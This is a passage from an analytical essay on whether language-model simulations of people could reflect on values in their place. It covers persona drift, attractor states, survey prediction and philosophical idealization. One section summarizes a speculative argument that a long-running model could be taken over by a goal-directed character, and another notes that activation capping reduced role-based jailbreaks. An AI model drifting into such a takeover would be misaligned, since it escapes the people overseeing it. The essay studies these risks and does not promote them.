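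Christiano answered that an AI has to be competent and leave people in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer, but does not need to know what they would value afterwards. He added that he would trust his future self's reasoning even if that person used a toaster without philosophical or mathematical understanding of its design, provided he had watched the engineer build it and checked that it worked. This may be a good defence of AI as an aid to reflection, but it does not help the substitution argument, in which the simulations do the reflecting. Their conclusions have to be right, because no living person is working through the questions alongside them.

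### Persona drift in long conversations

Researchers have measured how well models keep an assigned character over a few dozen turns of conversation. By 2024, Li and colleagues had found that models drift significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). They proposed that the instructions at the start influence the model less as the conversation grows. The same review cites research by Yan and colleagues in which models gradually dropped the constraints a user had set and returned to their default behaviour. *Stable Personas* (2026) cites a similar finding, that simulated people drift towards an "average persona". Either tendency would erase the differences between the people being simulated.

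In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues traced drift inside the models in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour as an assistant. The difference is a direction called the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it shows how close the model is to its default character at any moment.

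Other AI systems then played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing. They drifted far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Models that the researchers artificially pushed very far from the Assistant often began to write in a mystical or theatrical style.

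Simulated people would have good reason to ask what they are and whether their conclusions should count, though a long reflection would also cover subjects other than AI. Lu and colleagues found that pressing a model to reflect on its own workings was one of the main causes of drift. Yet the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. The drift therefore did not simply build up, and a practical question might bring a drifting model back.

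These experiments measured distance from the Assistant, and none of the models in them was imitating a real person. A simulation of a retired judge could stay at the same point on the axis while gradually turning into a different judge. The results do show that models are only loosely tied to the character their developers trained them hardest to play. A character that comes only from a prompt or a little fine-tuning may well be less stable.

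Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy. Whenever the activations h fell below a chosen value τ along the axis v, a formula raised them to that value:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In two of the models, this cut harmful replies to prompts that use a role to get around safety training by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on ability tests. A builder might look for a similar direction for one target and hold the simulation to it. But this would keep the simulation close to who the target was at the start, and the purpose of reflection is to let that person change. The builder would need to block drift while allowing growth, but both appear as movement away from the starting point.

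### Conversations that end in the same place

Simulated people would also talk with one another, often while running on the same model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. They turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for its subject so that replies on different subjects could be compared.

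Debates between two copies of the same model began in roughly the same region whichever model was used, then moved apart, each model's towards a region of its own. For all eight models compared this way, each model's final replies lay further from those of the nearest other model than they typically lay from one another. The same happened when the researchers dropped the opposing roles and simply asked both speakers to discuss the subject.

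Ko and Geiping recount the best-known case. Anthropic reported in 2025 that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made up mostly of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's positive tone, and the exaggerations compound.

In terms of the simple model above, such conversations have a strong tendency to return, but to the language model's habitual end point instead of the target's view. Simulated people could therefore converge falsely even without the conformity that Proma and colleagues measured. The debates are only suggestive evidence of this, because the speakers were not imitating individuals. The 384 numbers also reflect how a reply is written as well as what position it takes, so two speakers might sound more and more alike while still disagreeing.

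Mixing models would not remove the problem. When different models debated, each tended to move towards its partner's usual region, but some moved more than others. Claude Haiku drew other models towards its own habits, including commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily drawn towards theirs. In a mixed assembly, a simulated person's influence could depend partly on which company's model was simulating them.

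*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) suggests that much longer runs might fail in three stages. At first, the simulated people follow their instructions closely. Later, they retrieve scattered anecdotes from memory without regard to time or cause. Finally, they build new reflections on summaries of earlier summaries, including baseless claims, and collapse into a fixed pattern. This is a hypothesis, but any reflection too long for a model's prompt would have to rely on summaries of this kind.

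### Predicting the same people years later

Long-running surveys offer evidence over years instead of conversation turns. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, used the Americans' Changing Lives survey, which questioned the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. They gave 35 open base models a person's earlier answers, including those to the same question, and had the models predict the person's 2019 answer. The best model was right 65% of the time.

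Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy by another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much training computation, and that accuracy would level off at about 77% if current trends continued. They warn that these extrapolations are rough. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and the estimate leaves out retrieval and the later training that produces reasoning models, so current frontier systems could do considerably better than 65%.

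Jia and colleagues' test on Dutch households, in which the best simulation matched 53.6% of later answers, covered a shorter interval but compared topics. The distribution of simulated answers was closest to that of the real answers on politics and values, religion, and family. Jia and colleagues suggest that such views are more stable and follow more closely from information the model already has. This supports using simulations in surveys more than it supports premise 4, because accuracy on stable views does not show that a simulation can follow people when their views change. The researchers also grouped people by similarity of answers and then grouped the simulations separately. The two groupings had almost nothing in common.

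Simulated people change after life events, but seldom in the way real people do. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models each play 100 invented characters. Every character took a personality test, reflected on one of 11 life events, such as a divorce or a promotion, and took the test again. Their traits shifted about as often when research on people gave no reason to expect a change as when it did. Shifts in the expected direction were usually smaller than in people, and the changes varied between characters only a quarter to a third as much as they do between real people.

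*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) reports that models correctly predicted the direction of known psychological relationships in 84.3% of comparisons with published research, but could not reproduce how much an individual's states vary over time or how those states vary together. A simulation might correctly predict that losing a job tends to make people anxious, but fail to reproduce how one person's anxiety changes over a year of unemployment.

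Updating the weights may help. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called LifeMem and tests it on 100 respondents from a 15-round British survey. After every round, LifeMem trains a small set of extra weights for each simulated person on that person's life events, mixing in some older events so that the model does not forget them. It also looks up relevant events when it answers.

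The researchers then measured the distance between the simulated and real populations' patterns of change between rounds, where 0 means identical. With one model, the distance was 0.389 for simulations given only a basic profile, 0.363 for those given the person's full history in the prompt, and 0.333 for LifeMem. These gains are modest and apply to the population as a whole, not to individuals. The models were also small, with around 8 or 9 billion parameters.

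LifeMem depends on new facts about the real person, and a simulation several centuries into a reflection would have none. It could train only on its own conclusions, and if those had already drifted from what the person would think, further training would make the drift permanent. Ziems's and Jia's tests also rely on real data, since they predict people's later answers from what those people said earlier. None of their predictions depends on a long chain of the simulation's own earlier predictions, as every late step of a reflection would.

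### Whether imitations stay human-like

A more optimistic argument is that the characters language models play are imitations of human beings, so there is some chance that they would remain human-like on reflection, even after learning from far more of their own text than human text. Supporters say the argument depends on developers not using so much reinforcement learning that the model moves too far from its original training on human writing, and on nobody having it play inhuman characters.

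They also claim less than premise 4 needs. They hope such characters would stay human enough to keep treating people as beings whose interests count, and they allow that the characters might eventually fall into the peculiar tendencies of language models or change their own design too much. But a simulation could stay thoroughly human and still end up with the values of someone other than its target.

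*A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it for long enough* makes the opposing case. A model makes small systematic errors when it predicts text, and these affect its later predictions because each word it writes becomes part of the text it continues. The post suggests that some of the characters a capable model represents could be slightly better than others at influencing what comes next. Over a long run, these characters would gain influence until a single goal-directed one controlled the text, even if the run had begun with simulations of kindly scientists. The author presents this as an intuition and has little confidence in it.

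The post also considers an ideal model that predicts perfectly, and Kang's notation makes its argument exact. If z stands for a possible speaker, c for the text so far and u for the next words, then

Σ p(u | c) p(z | c, u) = p(z | c)

where the sum runs over everything that could come next. Averaged over many runs, the probability of each possible speaker stays the same, so perfect prediction favours no character over another.

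Consistency over a long run is poor evidence that a single simulation still represents the right person. Suppose a target's record fits Anna and Ben equally well, and they oppose assisted dying for different reasons. At some point the simulation has to say something that only one of them would say. The model then treats that statement as evidence about who is speaking and continues quite consistently as that person. Half of all runs will settle on Anna and half on Ben, so half will be wrong about the target even though the model never made an error.

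In practice, models make errors. According to the post, training does not remove them because a model generates no text while learning to predict it. This is true of base models. Reinforcement learning does train a model on text it has written, and could teach it to stay on course in long runs, but it rewards good answers rather than resemblance to the person being simulated. According to one reply to the post, the process is possible but probably doesn't matter, because people will build goal-directed agents on purpose long before one emerges by accident.

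The experiments on long conversations support a weaker version of the pessimistic case. Models do drift towards characteristic end points, but so far the drift has been in habits and tone, with no sign of a scheming agent taking over. The experiments give limited support to the advice to stay close to human text. Lu and colleagues found that the Assistant Axis also affects base models, where a push towards the Assistant makes the text sound more like a therapist or consultant. A base model therefore has some of the same pulls before any further training, though they are towards recognizable kinds of people.

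### The dispute over replicas of researchers

If simulations could think as their targets do over long periods, they would already be useful for less ambitious work than settling humanity's values, such as AI safety research. In 2025, supporters of digital replicas asked why nobody was running copies of well-known AI safety researchers such as Yudkowsky. They imagined hundreds of virtual researchers working in teams, or a digital Yudkowsky devising millions of tests for a new model. One supporter had built a replica of himself from about 8 megabytes of text. He reported that it generated and criticized ideas for his research and had helped design the software it ran on, but he did not yet expect brilliant insights from it.

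Critics replied that a good replica is much harder to make than supporters suppose. A model that speaks like a researcher still invents facts, loses track of its task and fails to learn from experience, as language models generally do. Others had asked models to comment on drafts in Yudkowsky's voice and found that the comments lacked the unusual insights that make his own valuable. A better replica might need a record of his unedited thoughts, which only he could supply. The cost of running hundreds of agents around the clock was another obstacle.

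The objection that language models are too distractible for long tasks is weaker than it was. *ContextEcho* (2026), which tests whether models keep their assigned manner during programming work, uses a real session with the coding agent Claude Code that ran to 1,242 turns and 9,643 steps. But agents can make many errors in programming and still finish, because they recover from them at a high rate. Faulty code crashes or fails a test, which gives agents frequent chances to correct it, whereas a mistake in moral reflection triggers no such warning.

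More capable models could also answer the complaint about insight without supporting premise 4. A replica of Yudkowsky that made a discovery he would never have made would be an excellent researcher but an inaccurate simulation. The inaccuracy wouldn't make the replica less useful for research, because other researchers can check a proof or rerun an experiment regardless of who produced it. But the substitution argument requires an accurate deliberator, because its conclusion is supposed to count as what the target would have thought.

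### Tests that researchers could run

One test would use philosophers who changed their minds. In 1982, Frank Jackson published a famous argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, but he later accepted physicalism. Researchers could give a simulation only his early writings, let it reflect at length, and compare its position and reasons with those in his later work. They would also need to simulate philosophers who kept their views, because a method that always led simulations to abandon their early positions would appear to predict Jackson's change.

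The main obstacle is that current models were trained on Jackson's later work and decades of commentary on it. Researchers could train a model only on text from before he changed his view, though it might then be too weak to reason well. Or they could simulate living philosophers now, seal the predictions, and compare them with the philosophers' next books. That would take years, but it would rule out the answers already being in the training data.

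Panel surveys could give quicker results because they already record how the same person's values and opinions change, as *Synthetic Personalities* notes. The German panel it uses has run for 41 years and interviewed more than 28,000 people in 2023. *Synthetic Personalities* reports simulations that reached 78.8% accuracy on withheld questions, but they filled in missing answers and did not have to predict how a person's answers would change.

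To test premise 4, researchers would start a simulation from someone's answers in one year. For each later round, they would give it only news, public events and its own previous answers. They could run a second simulation that received the person's real answers after every round. Errors would be accumulating if the first simulation fell steadily behind the second in accuracy, but not by much if both did equally well.

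Researchers could estimate e and r from the same data by counting how often a simulation that matched its target in one round failed to match in the next, and how often one that had failed matched again. They would have to allow for people who change an answer for no particular reason, and compare the results with the simplest forecast, that everyone repeats their last answer. But panels ask few questions about deep moral principles, and respondents usually go several years without anyone giving them a serious argument about those principles.

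The most direct test would have each person and their simulation deliberate separately for months, starting with the same question, reading the same material and hearing the same objections. The person should not see what the simulation writes, since Turchin warns that people can start to talk like their own model. Researchers would also run several copies of each simulation from the same starting point. If the copies reached very different conclusions, at most a few of them could correctly predict the person's.

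*SPASM* (2026), a system for generating long dialogues with stable characters, measures drift by repeating the same questions to a character at set points, such as what motivates them at this stage of life, and calculating how far the meaning of each reply has moved from the first. A simulated deliberator's replies should instead be compared with the real person's replies at the same point, because both ought to change. Researchers could then report a half-life, as *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* proposes, meaning the number of rounds after which fidelity has fallen to half its initial level.

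Even a perfect test result would leave a long reflection largely untested. Suppose 100 people each take 20 major steps over six months, and their simulations match them on all 2,000 steps. By a standard statistical rule, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, or 0.15% per step. At that rate, a simulation that couldn't recover from errors would have a 78% chance of leaving the path of the person it simulates within 1,000 steps.

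## Copying a person faithfully or improving on them

If premises 2 to 4 held without exception, each simulated person would conclude exactly what the target would have concluded, even where that conclusion came from prejudice, wishful thinking or a refusal to look at the evidence. A perfect copy of Aristotle might spend 10,000 years finding better defences of slavery. Premise 5 requires the simulation to end with the right kind of conclusion, so anyone who relies on that premise has to decide whether to copy people as they are or improve them first.

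### Three answers from one person

Clara's late father was a police officer who argued all his life that long prison sentences keep the public safe. She thinks she agrees with him because long sentences deter crime, but she holds the view mostly out of loyalty. When a newspaper reports evidence that long sentences deter very little crime, she skips the article.

Today, Clara says that judges should pass long sentences because these deter crime. If she thinks about it for ten years in her usual way, she never reads the studies on deterrence, but enough friends mention them to make her uneasy. She ends up defending long sentences as what criminals deserve, which those studies can't refute. If she instead reads the studies calmly, knowing why she used to avoid them, she decides that sentences should be shorter.

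In the earlier notation, f updates a brain's state in response to an input x, and g turns the state into words. If s₀ is Clara's state today, the three answers are

now: g(s₀)

after years of thought: g(sₙ), where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, xₜ)

under better conditions: g(s*ₙ), where s*ₜ₊₁ = f(s*ₜ, x*ₜ)

The stars mark deliberate changes to Clara's starting state or to what she later sees and hears. Making such changes before asking for a conclusion is called idealization. Some proposals would also change f, for instance by making her reason better.

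Premise 2 concerns the first answer, and premises 3 and 4 concern the second. A long reflection presumably needs something closer to the third answer, since its purpose is to find mistakes that people would otherwise keep. But that answer depends on which changes somebody decided to make, as well as on Clara and her circumstances.

### Full information

Philosophers idealize people partly to explain how someone can be wrong about what is good for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but would not benefit from it, because, unknown to her, they are incompatible. On the theories Sobel defends, her good depends on what she would want if she knew what the marriage would be like.

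In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, and sees which desires remain. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, who should ask himself which position he would prefer after this treatment. Rosati (1995) points out in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that Brandt required only the information available at the time.

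Peter Railton went further in 1986, in a definition that the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes. He imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of A's own mind, body, history and circumstances, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve A's ends. He calls the result A+. Railton defines what is good for A as whatever A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's actual position.

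The last step avoids a mistake known as the conditional fallacy. If Clara's good were what a fully informed Clara would want for herself, learning would never be good for Clara, because the informed version has nothing left to learn. Railton therefore treats A+ as an adviser. In his example, a man called Lonnie feels unwell and wants milk. An idealized Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help and would want the actual Lonnie to want those (summarized in Zhuang 2025, *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*).

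The same distinction applies to an improved simulation. An improved Clara who had absorbed all the research might see no need for a public inquiry into sentencing, but still recommend one to living people who have not read it. Her builders should ask what she would want people in our position to do, which may differ from what she would do in her own position.

Brandt and Railton define what is good for a person, but Clara's opinion is about what a state should do to other people. Applying their definitions to her opinion requires assuming that informed attitudes also settle moral questions, or are at least the best guide to them. Plans for a long reflection generally need an assumption like this.

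### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied idealization to humanity as a whole. It proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want under several conditions, which Yudkowsky explains with a character called Fred.

The first condition is that people knew more. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A would not help him. The second is that they thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. The third is that they were more like the people they wish they were. In another example, Fred plans to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which Fred himself believes is never a reason to kill. If Fred outgrew his hatred, as he hopes to, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count it as part of what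 Fred wants. The last condition is that people had matured together, because Yudkowsky does not want to know what someone would become after deciding everything alone in a padded cell.

The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and settled preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a later version in which people know everything the AI knows, consider all the arguments, and understand and control themselves better. In a comment quoted on the forum page *Coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky says he wants the AI to keep acceptable options open for each of the different views that idealized people might settle on.

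Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. Spread is unpredictability in what the person would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would object to getting a banana and also to not getting one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree, at medium distance they would need long education and argument before agreeing, and at long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

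Clara resembles a version of Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's wishes muddled. By the same test, Clara's are muddled if she would be dismayed to learn that decades of long sentences had protected nobody. If she would be unmoved and say the prisoners deserved it, her support for long sentences never depended much on deterrence, and correcting her beliefs about deterrence would change little.

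Yudkowsky would also let distant future selves forbid things more easily than demand them. In his view, people should listen when a future self they can't understand warns against an action, but they should want much better evidence before doing something specific on its advice. If spread and muddle grow too great, the AI should stop and call a programmer, so that people can see the attempt has failed. By contrast, a language model asked what Clara would conclude after 1,000 years will normally write a fluent answer, however little her record supports one.

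A forum discussion titled *CEV* raises a conflict within the proposal, because people's wishes become harder to reconcile the further they are extrapolated, particularly if everyone first becomes the person they wish to be. One participant therefore suggests extrapolating only what humanity agrees on now. This would make agreement easier, but would start from whatever prejudices most people share and so lose some of the benefit of reflection.

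### Whether one person can judge every life

Full-information theories rely on someone who understands all the options. Velleman objects to the idea that facts have one ideally vivid form. People can take in the same facts through a table, a photograph or a story, and each may leave them with different desires. Clara could learn about sentencing from reoffending rates, a victim's account of the crime or a prisoner's letters to his daughter. All three might be accurate, and each might leave her with a different opinion.

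Anyone who writes prompts for a simulation constantly faces this problem. Chen and colleagues found that rewording one instruction can reverse most of a model's verdicts.

A second objection, from Sobel's 1994 paper *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concerns the adviser's experience. The forum post *Against utilitarianism*, by Gwern Branwen, reconstructs it as a choice among three advisers, each of which fails. The first learns about possible lives without living them, and misses what only experience reveals. The second lives them one after another and remembers them all. The order then matters, because someone who remembers many first kisses can no longer learn what a first kiss is like for a person who has never kissed anyone. The third forgets each life before starting the next, so it can experience every first kiss as a first. But it judges each life from inside that life, and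 its verdicts may contradict one another.

Sobel concludes that full-information theories idealize away limitations the adviser needs. In a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), he writes that these limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Rosati argues that no adviser could have the right personality. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only by already being a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change personality so completely between them that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference. Rosati also objects that even a coherent adviser might have no authority. For example, an adviser may need empathy to understand how a woman's bluntness hurts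 her friends. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may care no more about the adviser's advice than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-lover would order.

A language model seems much like the adviser that Rosati thinks is impossible, because it can write as a sympathetic person and then as an obtuse one. Her question about whose preference decides between the two also applies to the model. If the model prefers one life, that preference may come from the Assistant character its developers trained rather than from the person it is simulating.

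Norlin replies that Rosati attacks only full information, and that a theory requiring people to know as much as they can could escape her arguments. Murphy makes a similar suggestion. Gerald Beaulieu answers Rosati's worry about authority in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) by counting a person's ideals among the motives that make up who they are. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, an adviser with more empathy speaks for something she already cares about.

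Branwen rejects the assumption that an adviser must never be wrong. He argues that if it is allowed to err sometimes, it can also be allowed to contradict itself occasionally or know a little less than everything. He adds that Sobel's standard would rule out every moral theory, since any agent can face questions it cannot answer. A participant in the discussion suggests that when some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may not be comparable. In 2009, Sobel still thought that informed-desire theories were the most plausible accounts of well-being available, despite these unsolved problems.

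Simulations and emulations would make Sobel's third adviser practical. An operator could start several copies of Clara from the same state, give each a different life, and collect their verdicts. Stephen Campbell, whose 2006 thesis Branwen summarizes, proposed comparing lives in pairs and breaking ties with a points system. This method could turn the copies' verdicts into a ranking. The copies would still disagree about what matters, and the ranking would depend partly on how the operator counted their verdicts.

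### Choosing between idealized selves

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealize a person's attitudes at all. You charge a watch's battery because the correct time does not depend on what the watch displays. If the display determined the correct time, a flat battery would not matter. Similarly, improving Clara's judgement makes sense if there is a moral truth for her to find, but if her attitudes determine what is valuable for her, Enoch sees no reason to prefer her improved attitudes to her present ones.

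Sobel replies that facts about the options exist independently, even if values do not. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, researchers would have them cleanse their palate between flavours, keep them equally hungry and vary the order. These precautions let the person respond to the ice cream as it really tastes, and researchers could take them without knowing which flavour the person ought to prefer. Similarly, someone who wants a thing because of a false belief about it in a sense wants something else.

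This is a good defence of giving people information, but a weaker one of changing the other things idealizers usually want to change, such as impatience, inconsistency or hatred. Clara's loyalty to her father, for example, stops her from finding out that her belief about the deterrent effect of long sentences is false, but the loyalty does not itself make her wrong about anything.

Many philosophers hope to resolve such conflicts through reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit. Suppose Clara believes that a state may make people suffer only to protect others, that a burglar her father arrested deserved his ten years in prison, and that the sentence protected nobody. She can give up the principle, change her mind about the burglar, or dispute the evidence that the sentence protected nobody.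 Any of these would make her beliefs consistent, so the same process could produce at least three different versions of her.

Facts alone may not determine which of them is best. For example, they may not settle how much weight Clara should give to a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. Physicists can prefer simple theories if these have predicted experiments well, but there may be no experiment that shows simplicity to be a virtue in ethics. It is also not always clear which experiences inform people and which corrupt them. A novel could contain no false statements or bad arguments and still turn most altruists who read it into egoists, who then think it opened their eyes. An altruist deciding whether an idealized self should read it cannot settle the matter by predicting that they will approve afterwards.

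A person's present wishes may not be a good basis for choosing the procedure, because they may conflict too, and because some people, perhaps including Clara, would choose a procedure that protected their favourite beliefs from criticism. Letting the idealized self choose is circular, because someone first has to decide which idealized self to ask. Almost any self, even a brainwashed one, would approve of the procedure that produced it, so its approval is a poor test of the procedure.

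Zhuang finds a related difficulty in Railton's theory. David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his flat. The difficulty is explaining how anyone could know that an idealized David would want him to go to the festival. If we first have to know that music is good for David, the theory is circular. If we infer it from his present love of music, his good depends on his present psychology. If we say that he would love music once idealized, the actual David may have no reason to care. The second answer mainly troubles Railton, who wanted values to be independent of people's opinions. A builder of simulations could accept it, but would then need evidence from the living person for every improvement.

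Defenders of idealization can hope that most reasonable procedures lead to similar conclusions. Even if they do not, idealized selves who disagree about much else might all reject torturing animals for fun, and a present self who was tempted by it would have good reason to listen to them. Defenders could also treat idealized selves as advisers whom people may consult and overrule. Disagreement among the advisers would then matter less, but defenders would have to give up the idea that any of them defines what is right. People with firm convictions have more to lose from deferring to a procedure they do not understand than people who are still unsure what they value.

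### The dilemma for simulations

Both options raise a serious problem for the substitution argument. A faithful simulation of Clara keeps the avoidance that reflection ought to overcome, and running it faster only lets her build up her defences sooner. An improved simulation depends on what its builder considers an improvement. One builder would remove her loyalty as a bias, while another would keep it, believing that caring about what one's father stood for is part of a good life.

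The dilemma also applies to emulations, but anyone who wants an emulated Clara to read the studies has to give them to her, and removing her loyalty means editing the emulation. A log could record either change for others to examine. An emulation can also differ from the original by accident, for example if it uses the wrong rules for how synapses change. There is no particular reason to expect such accidents to make someone more consistent and better informed.

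Language models tend to make the people they simulate more knowledgeable and consistent, even without being asked. In the survey tests, simulations often knew answers that the real people did not and held opinions that were too consistent. These are errors in copying the person, but an observer who expects reflection to change people in the same ways could mistake them for wisdom.

Clara's case shows how this could happen. The studies she avoids are probably in the model's training data. To imitate her, the model has to write as if it did not know their results, even when she meets an argument that depends on them. If it fails, simulated Clara may abandon her father's view within a few exchanges. An observer who favours shorter sentences might conclude that she had reflected well, although the real Clara would have skipped the argument.

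Ideological bias can also make a simulation look like an improvement on its target. Peng's twins were more willing than their targets to pay taxes for universal healthcare, which some readers would call moral progress and others a mistake. If everyone who checks a simulation shares the model's leanings, nobody may notice that its views differ from the target's.

### Whether an error of fidelity could be an improvement

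A simulation's answer can be better than the one the real person would give. If simulated Clara correctly says that long prison sentences do little to deter crime, she knows something the real Clara should know. Sobel's defence of idealization would favour an opinion formed with that knowledge. So builders cannot dismiss a change just because they did not intend it.

They do have to ask whether the new information affected Clara's opinion through her other beliefs. After learning about deterrence, she might support shorter sentences, or she might fall back on the idea that criminals deserve to suffer. A model that knows the studies but little about Clara will tend to get the facts right but draw the conclusion typical of informed people instead of hers.

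Extra consistency is harder to defend as an improvement. A simulation that never had the target's conflicting beliefs appears to be in reflective equilibrium, although nobody has weighed those beliefs against each other. In the burglar case, the model might leave out the belief that the burglar deserved ten years, because people who accept the principle about suffering do not usually hold that belief. The real Clara might have kept it and given up the principle.

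Researchers could test whether information caused a change by reversing the information. They would invent a country and a sentencing reform, so that the model could not already know the outcome, and give one copy of Clara a report that the reform reduced crime and another a report that it did not. If both copies moved equally far towards shorter sentences, the difference between the reports would not explain the shift, and the model's own tendencies probably would. If they moved in opposite directions, the researchers could compare each shift with the shifts of real people who had read the same reports.

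The living target could also judge the result. Researchers would show Clara the simulation's reasons, together with the studies, and ask whether she accepted the conclusion. This corresponds to Yudkowsky's short distance, and he thinks people helping a friend should go no further. In his view, a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees has settled the matter. At medium distance, Clara would need months of reading first, and researchers would struggle to tell whether she had learned something or just been worn down. Her agreement would be better evidence if she had also heard the best case for her old view.

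No such check works after very long reflection. Suppose Clara recommends something after a simulated millennium that no living person can understand. She may have discovered a value that we lack the concepts for, or the model may have reached one of its habitual end points. Builders who accept only the conclusions they understand will reject most of what a long reflection might discover, but if they accept the others too, they can't tell wisdom from a malfunction. An emulation could also become incomprehensible, but its builders would have some reason to think that the process behind the result was still human.

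### Changing one condition at a time

A compromise would be to begin with the most faithful copy available, then change one declared condition at a time and compare the conclusions. Sobel notes that researchers could run his ice-cream test double-blind, so that nobody involved can favour a particular answer. Similarly, the builders would publish the conditions, and their reasons for choosing them, before seeing any simulation's results. This would make it harder for them to keep adjusting Clara until she agreed with them.

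The table shows invented results for Clara's support for long sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Support for long sentences |
|---|---|
| Faithful copy | 80 |
| Reads the studies | 74 |
| Learns why she avoided them | 76 |
| Reads the studies and learns why she avoided them | 35 |

Changing both conditions together lowers her support to 35, although the drops of 6 and 4 points from changing each alone suggest it would be 70. Without insight into her motives, she explains the studies away, and the insight alone gives her little to reconsider. Builders would therefore have to test combinations of changes as well as single ones. Five conditions have 32 combinations, or 326 possible sequences if order also matters, as Sobel's first-kiss example suggests.

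This is one task where cheap simulations have an advantage. At the earlier illustrative price of $876 for a year of thought, running 326 versions of Clara for ten years each would cost about $2.9 million. Emulations that each occupied thousands of chips would cost far more.

Comparing conditions would also cancel some errors. If the model always overstated Clara's support by 10 points, the differences between conditions would still be right. But comparison would not cancel errors in predicting how strongly she reacts. Even Park's richer simulations overstated experimental effects almost fivefold, and an error of that size would turn a real change of 6 points into one of 29.

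Language models have another problem here that emulations do not. When builders have an emulated Clara read the studies, they change only what she knows. When they add "Clara has read forty studies of deterrence" to a language model's prompt, the sentence also changes the model's estimate of what kind of person Clara is. In Kang's notation, where z stands for the possible speakers, c for Clara's record and r for the added sentence, the model's answer now depends on p(z | c, r) instead of p(z | c). People who read forty studies of deterrence tend to be better educated than average, and perhaps less attached to their fathers' opinions, so the model now partly simulates someone other than Clara.

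They could put the studies themselves into the text and let Clara respond to them. But the real Clara would stop reading, so a text in which she carries on is already more likely to be about a different person. Training might teach a model to separate how reading changes a person from what the choice to read indicates about them, if the examples came from people whom researchers had picked at random to read something they would normally avoid. Because the readers were picked at random, the fact that they read it would not be evidence of what they were like beforehand.

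Even accurate comparisons would not show which condition to use. If Clara's conclusion stayed the same under every condition, the builders' views about improvement would not affect it. If it changed only when she learned the facts, Sobel's argument would give her a reason to prefer the informed version. If it changed only when the builders removed her loyalty to her father, Yudkowsky would ask whether she wants that loyalty to count. She might say that she does, and that she would rather be wrong about prisons than stop caring what her father thought.

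## Whether a simulated conclusion binds anyone

Suppose Clara's builders choose conditions she approves of, and her simulation correctly predicts what she would conclude under them. Clara can still ask why she should adopt that conclusion now, and everyone else can ask why it should matter to them. Premise 6 is that the conclusion gives people a reason to accept it.

Doctors face a similar question when a patient is unconscious and someone else has to decide for them. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides the usual rule for such cases into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. An accurate simulation would answer the factual question, but the moral claim needs a separate argument.

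### Forecasts and conclusions that someone has reached

A mathematician who once worked through a proof and found it sound can keep relying on the theorem after forgetting the steps. If she never studied the proof, a friend who knows her well might tell her that it would have convinced her. The friend may be right, but is only predicting what she would conclude.

An emulation would work through the reasons with a copy of the target's mind, so someone would have reached the conclusion. If the emulation counts as the target, its conclusion is like the proof that the mathematician once checked. If it is a new person, its conclusion is more like the word of a colleague who thinks exactly as she does. A language-model simulation predicts the words the target would end with, which may amount to no more than the friend's forecast. Even if the model reasons its way to the conclusion, the target has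 not reached it.

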